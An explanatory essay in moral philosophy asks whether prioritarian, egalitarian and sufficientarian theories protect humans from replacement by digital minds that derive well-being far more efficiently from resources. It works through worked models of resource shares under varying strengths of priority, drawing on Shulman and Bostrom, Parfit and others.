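# Do prioritarian and egalitarian theories protect humans from replacement by happier digital minds?

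## What is the replacement problem, and how do the revised theories differ from utilitarianism?

The replacement problem arises for moral theories that evaluate outcomes by how well off the beings in them are. Suppose that some digital minds (minds that run on computer hardware) have well-being that counts morally, and that they turn energy and money into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. A theory that simply adds up well-being then seems to imply that it would be better for digital minds to exist in place of humans. This replacement could happen because someone kills the humans, because humans run short of resources, or just because no new humans are born. "Well-being" here means how good a life is, as a whole, for the one who lives it. A life at the neutral level, zero, is neither good nor bad for that being.

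Philosophers have long had other reasons to object to simply adding up welfare. Some give extra weight to the worse-off, some value equality, and some give priority to people who lack enough. They developed these revisions mostly with humans in mind, and it is not obvious what they imply when we compare humans with minds that are much happier or much more numerous.

### From the utility monster to digital minds

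The problem goes back to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of well-being, would apparently have to give everything to such a monster. Nozick thought this was an embarrassment for them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit replied that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life. But he added that a huge population could have the same effect as one such life, and that this is easy to imagine.

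In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that digital minds could become real utility monsters. They consider that name pejorative and use "super-beneficiary" instead, meaning a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They distinguish this from a "super-patient", a being with higher moral status than a human, whose interests would count for more even if they were no stronger. They list nine ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, which fall roughly into two kinds.

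Each digital mind could have more well-being than a human in several ways. Fast hardware could fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Designers could leave out the boredom and tolerance that limit human pleasure. They might also make pleasure more intense than humans can feel. Evolution had more reason to produce intense pain than intense pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. An engineer need not copy this imbalance. Shulman and Bostrom add that digital minds could have superhumanly strong preferences and superhuman amounts of goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement.

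The remaining routes mostly yield more minds, or more satisfied minds, from a given stock of resources. Software can be copied quickly, and a digital mind may also need little energy. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Satisfying a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist takes no resources. A few giant minds would produce the most well-being if well-being grows faster than resource use as minds get larger, while vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most if it grows more slowly.

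The evidence for these routes is uneven. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a critique for Arb Research, David Mathers (2022) observes that Shulman and Bostrom call low living costs plausible without citing support. He also doubts that the maximum intensity of pleasure can differ between conscious minds. However, Shulman and Bostrom's case needs only one of the nine routes to work.

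Mathers also raises a more important objection, which concerns what the argument is about. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an efficient individual, yet the first item on their list is rapid reproduction. The fact that digital minds will outnumber humans shows only that they will produce more well-being in total, not that they use resources better, either individually or as a group. Mathers allows that the mistake may be little more than putting a passage in the wrong section, but it conflates quite different possibilities, as some invented figures illustrate.

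| Population | Minds per unit of resources | Well-being of each mind | Well-being per unit of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Happier digital minds | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cheaper digital minds | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Merely numerous digital minds | 1 | 10 | 10 |

A utilitarian has no reason to take a unit of resources from a human and give it to minds that are merely numerous, even if there are a trillion of them. A utilitarian is indifferent between happier minds and minds that need fewer resources, since both yield 1,000 in well-being per unit of resources. A revised theory on which well-being counts for less at high levels reduces the advantage of the happier minds. It does not reduce the advantage of the minds that need fewer resources, because they are no better off than humans and their advantage is that one unit supports a hundred of them.

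### What total utilitarians would prefer

Total utilitarians rank outcomes by the unweighted sum of the well-being of all N beings, w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N. According to Shulman and Bostrom, this view implies that if super-beneficiaries already exist and everyone complies, humans ought to transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish once humans are no longer useful as a means. If super-beneficiaries do not exist yet, the view implies that a future full of them would be immensely attractive and that failing to create them would be a catastrophe.

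Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend acting on this ranking, and accepting it does not by itself commit anyone to acting on it. Utilitarianism and its rivals are treated here as axiologies, the term used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) for rankings of outcomes as better or worse. Someone can accept such a ranking and also accept a rule against killing or against taking what belongs to others. They could think a world of digital minds better than a world of humans and still condemn whoever brought it about by force. Such rules would be some comfort to humans, but less than it seems, because humanity could also dwindle without anyone breaking them.

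All of this applies only if digital minds have well-being, and it is unsettled whether any existing AI system does. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) stresses that nobody knows which entities are conscious or how to test for consciousness. *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of blissful AIs, but it agrees that there is no conclusive proof of AI sentience.

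### Three revisions of utilitarianism

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, assigned well-being levels to a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. In the city, where the disabled child can get special treatment, the healthy child would be at 20 and the disabled child at 10. In the suburb, the healthy child would be at 25 and the disabled child at 9. The suburb has the greater sum, 34 against 30, so utilitarians favour it. Nagel felt that the disabled child's smaller gain was more urgent.

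Parfit's figures measure benefits, not money. He stipulates that each unit is an equal benefit to whoever receives it, so going from 9 to 10 is worth as much to one child as going from 24 to 25 is to the other. Utilitarians already favour giving money to the poor in many cases, because the poor usually get more out of it. The disagreement with utilitarians begins only when the benefits are equal, or when the worse-off person would benefit less.

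**Prioritarianism** is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Prioritarians put each being's well-being through a weighting function g before they add:

value of an outcome = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N)

The function g always rises but gradually flattens, so more well-being is always better, but each further unit adds less value than the one before. Prioritarianism is a family of views, one for each choice of g. To favour the city on Parfit's figures, a prioritarian must value one unit for the disabled child above five units for the healthy one. Some familiar functions are not steep enough at low levels of well-being to give that result.

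| Weighting function g(w) | Value of the disabled child's gain, 9 to 10 | Value of the healthy child's gain, 20 to 25 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| w (utilitarian) | 1 | 5 | Suburb |
| √w | 0.162 | 0.528 | Suburb |
| Natural logarithm of w | 0.105 | 0.223 | Suburb |
| −1/w | 0.0111 | 0.0100 | City |

Prioritarians differ in how far they would go to protect the worse-off. A mild prioritarian will often agree with the utilitarian when the gains to the better-off are large, and the gains to super-beneficiaries may be very large.

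**Egalitarianism** about outcomes is the view that it is in itself bad if some are worse off than others. On this view alone, a world where everyone is at 10 is no worse than one where everyone is at 100. Most egalitarians therefore also care about total welfare and weigh it against equality. In a two-person case, they might add up the two people's welfare and subtract k times the gap between them. The city then scores 30 − 10k and the suburb 34 − 16k, so the city ranks higher whenever k is greater than two thirds. Such a view is open to the "levelling-down" objection that it implies a loss to the better-off is in one way good even when it helps no one.

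Egalitarians and prioritarians can agree about the two children for different reasons. Parfit illustrates the prioritarian reason by comparing being badly off to being at high altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were below them. Prioritarians likewise think that what matters is how low a person's level is, whether or not anyone else's is higher. Egalitarians care about how people's levels compare. The two views differ partly in their reasons, since a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that any prioritarian ranking of outcomes for a given set of people can also be written as total well-being minus some measure of inequality. However, an egalitarian may choose a measure of inequality that no prioritarian ranking could match, and then the two will also disagree about outcomes.

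**Sufficientarianism** is the view that people below a threshold of "enough" have priority over those above it. On one standard version the priority is absolute, so no gain to people above the threshold can outweigh a loss to someone below it, however large the gain and however many people receive it. Defenders of this version weigh benefits below the threshold as prioritarians do and add up benefits above it as utilitarians do. Their advice to Nagel's parent depends on the threshold. If it is 10, they favor the city, because both children have enough only there. If it is 8, both children have enough in either place, so they favor the suburb for its larger total, as utilitarians do.

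### Two principles that tell the theories apart

Under the *Pigou-Dalton principle*, an outcome improves when a better-off person loses some well-being and a worse-off person gains the same amount, provided the gap between them shrinks and nobody else is affected. Suppose four people have well-being levels of 10, 2, 25 and 5. Moving three units from the first to the second leaves them at 7, 5, 25 and 5. The total is 42 both times, so utilitarians consider the outcomes equally good. Prioritarians consider the second outcome better, and egalitarians normally do too. Sufficientarians accept the principle below their threshold but not for transfers between people who both have enough.

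The Pigou-Dalton principle gives humans limited protection because it is about transfers of well-being, while humans and digital minds would compete for resources. In the earlier table, a unit of resources gives a human 10 units of well-being and a happier digital mind 1,000. Moving that unit from the digital mind to the human reduces total well-being by 990, so the principle doesn't apply. Whether the transfer is an improvement depends on how strongly the particular theory favours the worse-off.

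*Separability* is the principle that beings unaffected by a choice make no difference to which outcome is better. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how a theory can violate it. Suppose a policy would move Able from 50 to 54 and Baker from 100 to 90, while Rick, who lives far away, stays at 70. One way to make a ranking depend on people's relative positions is to multiply the lowest level in each outcome by 3, the middle one by 2 and the highest by 1, and add the results. The policy then raises the score from 390 to 392. If Rick is at 10 instead, the same policy lowers the score from 230 to 228, only because Rick now has the lowest level.

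Utilitarians and prioritarians accept separability, as do sufficientarians of the kind described above, but many egalitarians reject it. These egalitarians think a distant population of blissful digital minds can change how much it matters to help a human at a given level of well-being, because the human may now be far worse off than others. Prioritarians think the distant population makes no difference to how much this matters.

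### Who exists, and what would count as protection

Parfit assumes in his lecture that the same people exist in every outcome, and Nagel's parent has two children wherever the family lives. These are *fixed-population comparisons*. Many choices about digital minds, such as a company's decision whether to run a million new minds, involve *variable-population comparisons*, in which the outcomes differ in who exists and how many exist. Shulman and Bostrom make a corresponding distinction when they ask how to share the world with super-beneficiaries who already exist and, separately, whether to create them.

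A theory may do well when the number of people is fixed and badly when it varies. The function −1/w favoured the disabled child, but its values are all negative, so every new life at a positive level would count as making the world worse, however happy it was. Adding a constant to g would fix this without affecting the comparison between the two children, because both outcomes contain two people and would gain the same amount. But when numbers vary, the constant matters a great deal because it is added again for each new being. A prioritarian who wants to compare populations of different sizes must therefore decide where g equals zero. The natural choice is the neutral level, which also makes it easiest to understand *total prioritarianism*, the view that ranks worlds by the sum of g over everyone who ever lives in them. Total utilitarians also face problems when numbers vary, notably the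 "repugnant conclusion" that enough lives barely worth living would be better than any smaller population of excellent ones.

Whose well-being goes into the sum also matters. Prioritarians have mostly written as if the population included only human persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts this premise but calls it problematic. Keeping it would protect humans from replacement, but only by excluding digital minds, and the replacement problem is based on the assumption that they count.

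"Protecting humans" can mean at least three things. The first is that humans who already exist keep enough resources to live well. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest several minimum shares, including one quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources for each person. For about eight billion people, that adds up to about 0.0008 per cent of those resources, which would still make everyone rich by present standards. The second is that more humans come to exist, since a last generation could live comfortably and have no successors. The third is that a world without humans, even one where digital minds are thriving, ranks as worse than a world that includes humans.

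Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. They think ordinary humans might find this at least 90 per cent as good as having everything, given how rich a digital economy could be. Mathers complains that they do not explain this step, and guesses that they assume extra resources matter less and less to people who already live very well. Existing humans could thrive and have descendants under this compromise, but total utilitarians would still rank it slightly below giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom defend the human share as a hedge against moral error and as a sensible bargain between people with different values, so the share is safe only as long as the bargain holds.

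## If happier digital minds already exist, does priority to the worse-off protect humans' share?

Shulman and Bostrom's compromise leaves humans 0.01 per cent of resources for reasons of prudence. Prioritarians might have a more principled reason to reserve something for humans. If digital minds are much happier than humans, a benefit to a human counts for more than an equal benefit to a digital mind, because the human is worse off. But digital minds get larger benefits from the same resources, and there may be far more of them.

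To weigh these considerations, suppose the population is fixed and the only decision is how to divide resources among existing humans and digital minds. Suppose also that the digital minds are better off, since otherwise priority to the worse-off would favor them too.

### How strong is the priority?

Economists often use a family of weighting functions with one adjustable number, ε (epsilon), which sets the strength of priority:

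g(w) = w^(1−ε) / (1−ε), or the natural logarithm of w when ε = 1

At ε = 0 the formula gives w, so the prioritarian agrees with the utilitarian. The three other functions in the example of Nagel's two children also belong to the family. The square root has ε = 0.5 (the formula gives 2√w, but doubling every value doesn't change any ranking), the logarithm has ε = 1, and −1/w has ε = 2.

If one being is K times as well off as another, a small benefit to the better-off one counts 1/K^ε as much as the same benefit to the other. At ε = 2, the benefit counts a quarter as much if the better-off being is twice as well off, and a millionth as much if it is a thousand times as well off.

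Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, give an argument for using this family. Its members are the only prioritarian functions whose rankings stay the same when we change the unit of well-being. But the family cannot rank outcomes in which anyone's well-being is negative, so the models below cover only lives above the neutral level.

As ε rises without limit, the ranking approaches "leximin", which gives absolute priority to whoever is worst off. *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* (Adler 2024) describes prioritarianism as covering the range between utilitarianism and leximin. Few people accept leximin itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pill that could either cure many people of a serious chronic illness or stop one person's headaches from getting slightly worse. The person with headaches also has the illness, and so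 is slightly worse off than the others. Leximin favours preventing the worse headaches, however many people the pill could cure.

Nagel's example of the parent gives some idea of how high a reasonable ε might be. On Parfit's figures, the city is better than the suburb only if ε is at least about 1.9. So anyone who accepts this family of functions and agrees with Nagel that the city is better, given those figures, must give quite strong priority to the worse-off.

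### One human and one digital mind

Suppose that a human gets well-being r from resources r, while a digital mind gets k times r. Moving one unit of resources from the digital mind to the human then lowers the digital mind's well-being by k units and raises the human's by one. Adler calls such a transfer "leaky", because the recipient gains less well-being than the giver loses. If k is 1,000, 99.9 per cent of the well-being taken from the digital mind is lost.

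A prioritarian will accept the leak if the human is badly enough off by comparison. When the digital mind is K times as well off as the human, the human's unit of well-being has K^ε times the weight of a unit for the digital mind, and the transfer costs the digital mind k units. So the transfer is an improvement as long as K^ε is greater than k. The best split is where the two are equal, which means that the digital mind ends up k^(1/ε) times as well off as the human. Since the digital mind needs only 1/k as many resources as the human for any given level of well-being, it follows that

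resources per human ÷ resources per digital mind = k^((ε−1)/ε)

The table shows the best division of 100 units of resources when k = 1,000.

| Strength of priority | Human's share of resources | Human's well-being | Digital mind's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 (utilitarian) | 0% | 0 | 100,000 |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 99,900 |
| ε = 1 | 50% | 50 | 50,000 |
| ε = 2 | 97% | 97 | 3,065 |
| ε = 3 | 99% | 99 | 990 |
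| Absolute priority | 99.9% | 99.9 | 99.9 |

When ε = 1, the priority function is logarithmic, so doubling anyone's well-being is equally valuable. Since doubling anyone's resources doubles their well-being, how efficient they are makes no difference to their share. Greater efficiency gets the digital mind a larger share when ε is below 1, but a smaller one when ε is above 1, because it then counts for more that the digital mind needs less help to do well. A prioritarian with ε = 1.9, the lowest value that supports Nagel's judgement, would give the human about 96 per cent of the resources.

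So with one digital mind per human, prioritarianism can protect humans very well, but total well-being is much lower as a result. At ε = 2, the two beings have a total well-being of about 3,160, when the same resources could have produced 100,000.

Strong priority also has some strange implications for large benefits. Take ε = 2, and suppose that a human is at 10 and a digital mind at 1,000. Lowering the human to 9.9 then outweighs raising the digital mind to any level, even a trillion. Because −1/w never rises above zero, the digital mind's gain can't be worth more than 0.001, and the human's loss is worth slightly more than that.

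Nebel and Stefansson argue in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution* that the difficulty is general. They find that, in leading theories of distribution, a reasonable-looking aversion to small inequalities implies an unreasonable aversion to large ones, including in cases where half the population would gain an arbitrarily large amount. I think this is a serious objection to the values of ε that protect humans best.

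### A million digital minds for each human

The formula for the best split doesn't depend on how many digital minds there are, because it compares one human with one digital mind. At ε = 2, each human should still get about 32 times as much as each digital mind. But if there are a million digital minds for every human, humans as a whole get very little.

| Strength of priority | Humans' share, n = 1 | Humans' share, n = 1,000 | Humans' share, n = 1,000,000 |
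|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| ε = 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| ε = 2 | 97% | 3% | 0.003% |
| ε = 3 | 99% | 9% | 0.01% |
| Absolute priority | 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% |

The last row gives the upper limit on the share of resources that any prioritarian would give humans. Even someone who gives absolute priority to the worst-off will stop favouring humans once humans are as well off as the digital minds. At that point each human has k times the resources of each digital mind, so humans together have a share of k/(k+n). With k = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, this is about 0.1 per cent. The limit applies to every weighting function that rises at a decreasing rate, including those outside the ε family. If a human were already as well off as a digital mind, the human would have no greater priority, and an extra unit of resources would do more good for the digital mind.

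It may be a long time before there are a million digital minds per human. Caviola surveyed 67 experts in 2025. According to the reading guide *Digital Minds*, the top quarter of forecasters predicted that the capacity of digital minds could match that of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind. If that capacity were divided into a billion human-sized minds, there would be about one for every eight people. Humans would then get 89 per cent of resources at ε = 1, and over 99 per cent at ε = 2. But software is easy to copy, and each copy reduces the human share. At ε = 2, that share drops below half once there are more than 32 digital minds per human.

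A prioritarian has no obvious way to resist this other than giving priority to humanity as a group, because the weighting function doesn't depend on how many other minds there are.

### If extra resources bring less and less

The assumption so far, that well-being is proportional to resources, is unrealistic for humans. Adler and Treich work out a case that shows the difference diminishing returns make. A planner divides output between a present generation and a later one of the same size, and whatever the planner invests for the later generation grows before it is consumed. The later generation is like the digital minds because each unit set aside for it becomes more than one unit of consumption. A parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the well-being gained from extra consumption diminishes, with 0 meaning that well-being is proportional to consumption.

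Applied to humans and digital minds, their result replaces ε in the formula for the best split with α + ε(1−α). This is always closer to 1 than ε, so diminishing returns pull the split towards equal resources. With α = 0.5, k = 1,000 and one digital mind per human, even a utilitarian gives the human 0.1 per cent of the resources instead of nothing. At ε = 2, however, the human's share falls from 97 to 91 per cent, because extra resources do less for someone who already has most of them. At ε = 1, the split remains equal.

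The limit k/(k+n) also holds if k is defined as in Adler and Treich's set-up, where a digital mind with one unit of resources is as well off as a human with k units. Suppose instead that a digital mind gets k times the well-being a human would get from the same resources, and that well-being rises with the square root of resources. A human would then need k² times as many resources to be as well off as a digital mind, or a million times as many when k = 1,000. With a million digital minds per human, the limit on the human share would rise from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent. The exact limit therefore depends on proportionality, or something close to it. Whatever the exact limit, priority gives no reason to make humans better off than the digital minds.

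Human well-being might also stop rising altogether beyond some level of wealth. Giving humans more wealth than that would then be a waste on any of these views. Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, notes that Bostrom was sceptical of a similar idea in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, because an advanced civilisation might invent expensive new ways for humans to reach very high levels of well-being. If so, humans with a small share could lose a great deal even if they were rich by present standards.

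### When is a tiny share enough to live on?

A share of 0.003 per cent could make humans rich or be too small to keep them alive, depending on total resources. Suppose ε = 2 and there are a million digital minds per human. If total resources are a billion times what it takes to keep every human alive, each human gets about 32,000 times subsistence. If the total is only 10,000 times human subsistence, each human gets about a third of what they need to survive.

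At ε = 2, a human gets 32 times as much as each digital mind, so the human's share depends on how much there is for each digital mind. Great wealth does not guarantee that this share will be enough to live on. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if people keep producing digital minds for as long as the minds can earn enough to cover their running costs, competition could push wages down to the cost of running a mind. If that cost is a thousandth of what a human needs to subsist, 32 times as much is only about 3 per cent of human subsistence.

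Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the danger with a tax-funded universal basic income meant to compensate for unemployment caused by AI. If digital minds have as strong a claim to this income as humans, an equal stipend would have to fall below human subsistence. Rationing the money so that equal benefits get equal weight would be no better for humans, because the money that buys a human one day of life would buy a digital mind a year.

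To compare these schemes, suppose that one human needs 1,000 credits a year to live, each of a million digital minds needs one, and the fund contains a million credits.

| Scheme | Human receives | Each digital mind receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight to equal benefits | 0 | 1 credit | Digital minds get a full year, the human nothing |
| Equal stipend | Just under 1 credit | Just under 1 credit | Digital minds get almost a full year, the human about nine hours |
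| Stipend in proportion to need | 999 credits | 0.999 credits | Everyone gets a year less about nine hours |

Mathers defends something like the third scheme. Many countries pay disabled citizens benefits that others cannot claim, and few people consider this unfair to the others. By the same reasoning, a state could pay humans more because they need more, without discriminating against digital minds. In this example the human would receive 0.1 per cent of the fund, which equals the limit k/(k+n).

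In the simple model, a utilitarian would choose the first scheme, a prioritarian with ε = 1 the second, and someone who gives absolute priority to the worst-off the third. But the model is misleading about the second scheme, because it treats a human who has a thousandth of what they need to survive as having a poor life, when that human would soon die.

A more realistic model would count only what a human has above subsistence as contributing to well-being. Adler and Treich suggest setting the zero of the well-being scale at or below subsistence. They show that the ε family gives a kind of absolute priority to someone at zero, because the weight of a small benefit grows without limit as the recipient's well-being approaches zero. So if zero is at subsistence and ε is 1 or more, a prioritarian will keep every human above subsistence whenever there is enough for everyone, and apply the formula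 only to what is left over.

With weaker priority, even this is uncertain. At ε = 0.5, raising someone slightly above zero adds only a little value in total, and the resources spent on bare subsistence could go to digital minds instead. Suppose that a human who starves counts as having a well-being of zero, that there are very many digital minds, and that k is still 1,000. Then keeping the human alive is better only if each digital mind already has more than 1,000 times the resources a human needs to survive.

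Strong priority also doesn't help when there is too little for everyone. If the number of digital minds doubles to two million and the fund stays the same, stipends in proportion to need will keep everyone alive for only half the year. Shulman and Bostrom think a society might have to limit how fast digital minds reproduce, for example by issuing permits or requiring whoever creates a mind to post a bond that covers its needs. They argue that we would accept similar limits on ourselves if humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor.

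## Who would count as worse off, humans or digital minds?

In the previous section's models, digital minds are better off than humans by assumption. Without that assumption, giving priority to the worse off may count against humans. So prioritarians first have to work out who is worse off, and with digital minds the answer can depend on choices that seldom matter much when everyone is human.

### Happy moments in short lives

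Prioritarians usually apply the weighting function to lifetime well-being, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. On this view, relieving someone who is suffering today but has had an excellent life overall counts for less than relieving someone whose whole life has gone badly. A momentary prioritarian would instead apply the function to each being's well-being at each moment and add up the results.

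The two measures could give very different results for digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the owner of some hardware may want to delete an "obsolete" mind as soon as a more productive edition appears, because a copy of the new edition can start work at once. If current software practices continue, huge numbers of minds that are mature from the start and could live for a very long time might last only briefly, though they might be happy throughout.

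Suppose a human has one unit of well-being a year for 80 years, while a digital mind has ten units a year but its owner deletes it after one year.

| Measure of well-being | Human | Digital mind | Whose benefits count for more at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary (units per year) | 1 | 10 | The human's, by a factor of 100 |
| Lifetime (total units) | 80 | 10 | The digital mind's, by a factor of 64 |

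Shulman and Bostrom suggest that short-lived digital minds might have an especially strong claim to longer lives or some other compensation. Dying young is a large deprivation for a being that could have lived long, and it seems unfair when others live out their lives. If death is also bad in itself, apart from the life it cuts off, rapid turnover is worse because it involves more deaths for each year lived.

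However, a mind a thousand times as happy as the human in the table would have as much total happiness in 29 days as the human has in 80 years. Lifetime priority therefore favours short-lived minds over humans mainly when the minds are only moderately happier, or when they last for days or hours.

Neither measure is clearly better. Lifetime priority can seem callous towards someone who is in agony now but had a good past. Momentary priority, awkwardly, can favour giving a person less total well-being even when nobody else gains. With a square-root g, one year at 25 and one year at 1 score 5 + 1 = 6, while two years at 12 score about 6.9. A momentary prioritarian would therefore prefer the two years at 12, although the person's total well-being would be 24 instead of 26.

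Both measures also depend on how we measure time. Shulman and Bostrom think that subjective time is the right measure of how much someone gains from extra life. Bostrom and Shulman add that running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. On this view, a mind that runs a thousand times as fast as a human brain has lived for about 83 years if its owner deletes it after a month of clock time. A mind that runs at a hundredth of human speed for a century has lived for only one year.

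A momentary prioritarian who divided lives into calendar years would make a similar mistake. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human one, but was only as content as an ordinary human, would seem ecstatic because it would experience a thousand years' worth of contentment in each calendar year.

Running short-lived minds faster could also compensate them by giving them more subjective time. To fit 80 subjective years into one week, a mind would have to run about 4,200 times as fast as a human brain, which is within the range Shulman and Bostrom expect. But faster minds need more hardware, so their claims would still compete with those of humans.

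### One mind or a hundred copies?

Suppose a digital mind has 100 good years, each with one unit of well-being. With a square-root g, this life scores √100 = 10. If a hundred copies instead have one such year each, every copy scores √1 = 1 and the prioritarian total is 100. The utilitarian total is 100 in both cases. In general, when ε is below 1, dividing the same well-being equally among N minds multiplies the prioritarian total by N^ε.

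This is a problem because it may be unclear how many minds there are. If the hundred copies are a single subject who lives a hundred years in parallel, the correct score is 10. That subject has a lifetime total of 100 and is better off than a human with 80. If the copies are separate subjects, each has a total of 1 and is far worse off than the human. At ε = 2, a small benefit to one of the copies counts 10,000 times as much if they are separate subjects as it does if they are a single subject.

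Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of a program produce twice as much conscious experience as one run. That is enough for a utilitarian, but a prioritarian also needs to know whose experience it is. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original one. There is some reason to favor the second option. Two instances of an AI may resemble each other more closely than a human resembles their own much younger self, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances might share rights and responsibilities.

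Still, priority seems to depend on compensation. A person's good decade can make up for their bad one because the same person lives through both. If one copy is in pain while another enjoys itself, and neither can access the other's experience, the pleasure doesn't seem to make up for the pain. This is a reason to count simultaneously running copies as separate subjects. It doesn't apply to a mind that stops running and later restarts with its memories intact, which is more like a person who has slept.

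Some cases fall in between. Suppose a mind lives for 50 years, then someone makes 99 copies of it, and all 100 minds live for one more year. If the first 50 years count as part of every mind's life, each has lived for 51 years. If they count only for the original, the other 99 have lived for one year each and are among the worst-off beings in the world.

Momentary prioritarians avoid this problem. They score a hundred years at one unit a year as 100, whether one mind or a hundred minds live through those years. This is an advantage of the momentary measure, to weigh against its odd implications for single lives.

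### A common zero and a common scale

Utilitarians who compare outcomes for a fixed population need to know only how much each being gains or loses. Prioritarians also need to know how well off each being is to begin with, so they need a common zero point, as well as a common unit, for measuring the welfare of humans and digital minds.

Suppose that a human has a welfare level of 10 and could gain one unit, while a digital mind could gain two. A utilitarian would help the digital mind. With a logarithmic g, the human's gain is worth 0.095. The digital mind's gain is worth 0.182 if it starts at 10, but only 0.049 if it starts at 40. Knowing the size of both gains is therefore not enough to say whom a prioritarian should help if we are unsure where the digital mind's neutral level lies.

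Mistakes about the unit affect theories differently. If we underestimate all of a digital mind's well-being by a factor of ten, a utilitarian will give its gains a tenth of the weight they deserve. A prioritarian with ε = 2 will give them ten times too much weight, because the mind will also seem much worse off than it is. At ε = 1, the extra priority exactly offsets the underestimate of the gains.

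Fischer and Sebo (2024), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, argue that comparing the welfare of humans and AI systems is important and difficult, but may be possible. They illustrate one difficulty with an example in which an elephant's well-being can range from −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant's from −0.009 to 0.009. An elephant that is 10 per cent as badly off as it could be is at −0.09. An ant that is 50 per cent as badly off as it could be is at −0.0045, so the elephant is worse off. If we gave every animal a range from −1 to 1, the ant would seem worse off.

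Stretching every range to the same length can also move the neutral level away from zero. If a human's worst state is 20 times as far from neutral as their best, fitting the human range between −1 and 1 puts their neutral level at about 0.9. A mind that engineers designed to feel pleasure as intensely as pain would have its neutral level at 0.

Researchers estimate animals' welfare ranges from observable proxies, such as how much information a brain can process. Fischer and Sebo note that this makes sense only if the proxies track experience in similar ways across species, and that shared evolutionary origins give some reason to think they do. Silicon minds may lack those shared origins, but a trustworthy AI might be able to describe its experiences, which an ant can't do. Rough comparisons might be enough to show that one being is worse off than another, though prioritarians also need some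 idea of how much worse off it is to weigh gains to one against gains to the other.

Digital copies of human minds would be the easiest digital minds to place on a human scale of well-being. Shulman and Bostrom defend a *principle of substrate non-discrimination*, taken from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which holds that two beings have the same moral status if they function alike, have identical experiences and differ only in what they are made of. A companion principle extends this to beings that differ only in how they came into existence. On these principles, if a faithful emulation of a human brain has the same experiences as the original, a prioritarian cannot give benefits to it less weight just because it runs on a computer. Researchers could then change the emulation step by step and ask how each change affects its well-being.

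The principle does not cover minds that differ from humans in function or experience, which may be most digital minds. It also allows unequal treatment of beings with equal status. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of a life-saving treatment that should perhaps go to a younger person because they would benefit more. They also mention possible exceptions to the principle, since on some theories a being's status depends partly on its relationships, as with pets and babies. A human might then have higher status than a digital mind with the same inner life, but a digital mind with close ties to others might also have higher status than a lonely human.

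### Humans in the place of mice

Philosophers already face a version of this problem with animals. Even a mouse with a good life for a mouse seems to have far less well-being than most humans. If the same weighting function applies to both, a benefit to the mouse counts for much more than an equal benefit to a human. *Equality, Priority and Nonhuman Animals* (Pacheco Faria, 2014) accepts this and argues that egalitarians and prioritarians must give priority to animals because they are the worst off. Peter Vallentyne found the implication harder to accept. According to the Practical Ethics post *If you're an egalitarian, how come you're a speciesist?*, he gave the name "Problematic Conclusion" to the claim that humans should transfer substantial resources to animals for the sake of equality.

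Nils Holtug bases a benefit's priority on how much it increases well-being and how low the recipient's well-being is to begin with. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his account, neither depends on what kind of being receives the benefit. Applied consistently, the account would favour a mouse over a human, just as it favours a human over a happier digital mind, because the mouse has lower well-being.

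The philosopher Shelly Kagan rejects "unitarianism", the view that equal interests count equally, whoever has them. He argues that unitarians who care about distribution would have to devote great effort to helping animals, for example by leaving out expensive cheese for mice. He finds this absurd and concludes that animals have a lower moral status than people. In his book chapter *Hierarchy and the Value of Outcomes*, he proposes that an animal has a weaker distributive claim than a person at the same level of well-being, though he admits that his modified version of the priority view has problems.

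Kagan's view is convenient for humans as long as no other beings have greater capacities. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan accepts that there could be "superior beings" with a higher status than humans, which he finds humbling but not unacceptable. If digital minds surpass humans in the relevant psychological capacities as humans surpass mice, then on his view a human's low level of well-being will count for much less, just as a mouse's does. The principle of substrate non-discrimination wouldn't rule this out, because the digital minds would differ from humans in their capacities as well as in what they are made of.

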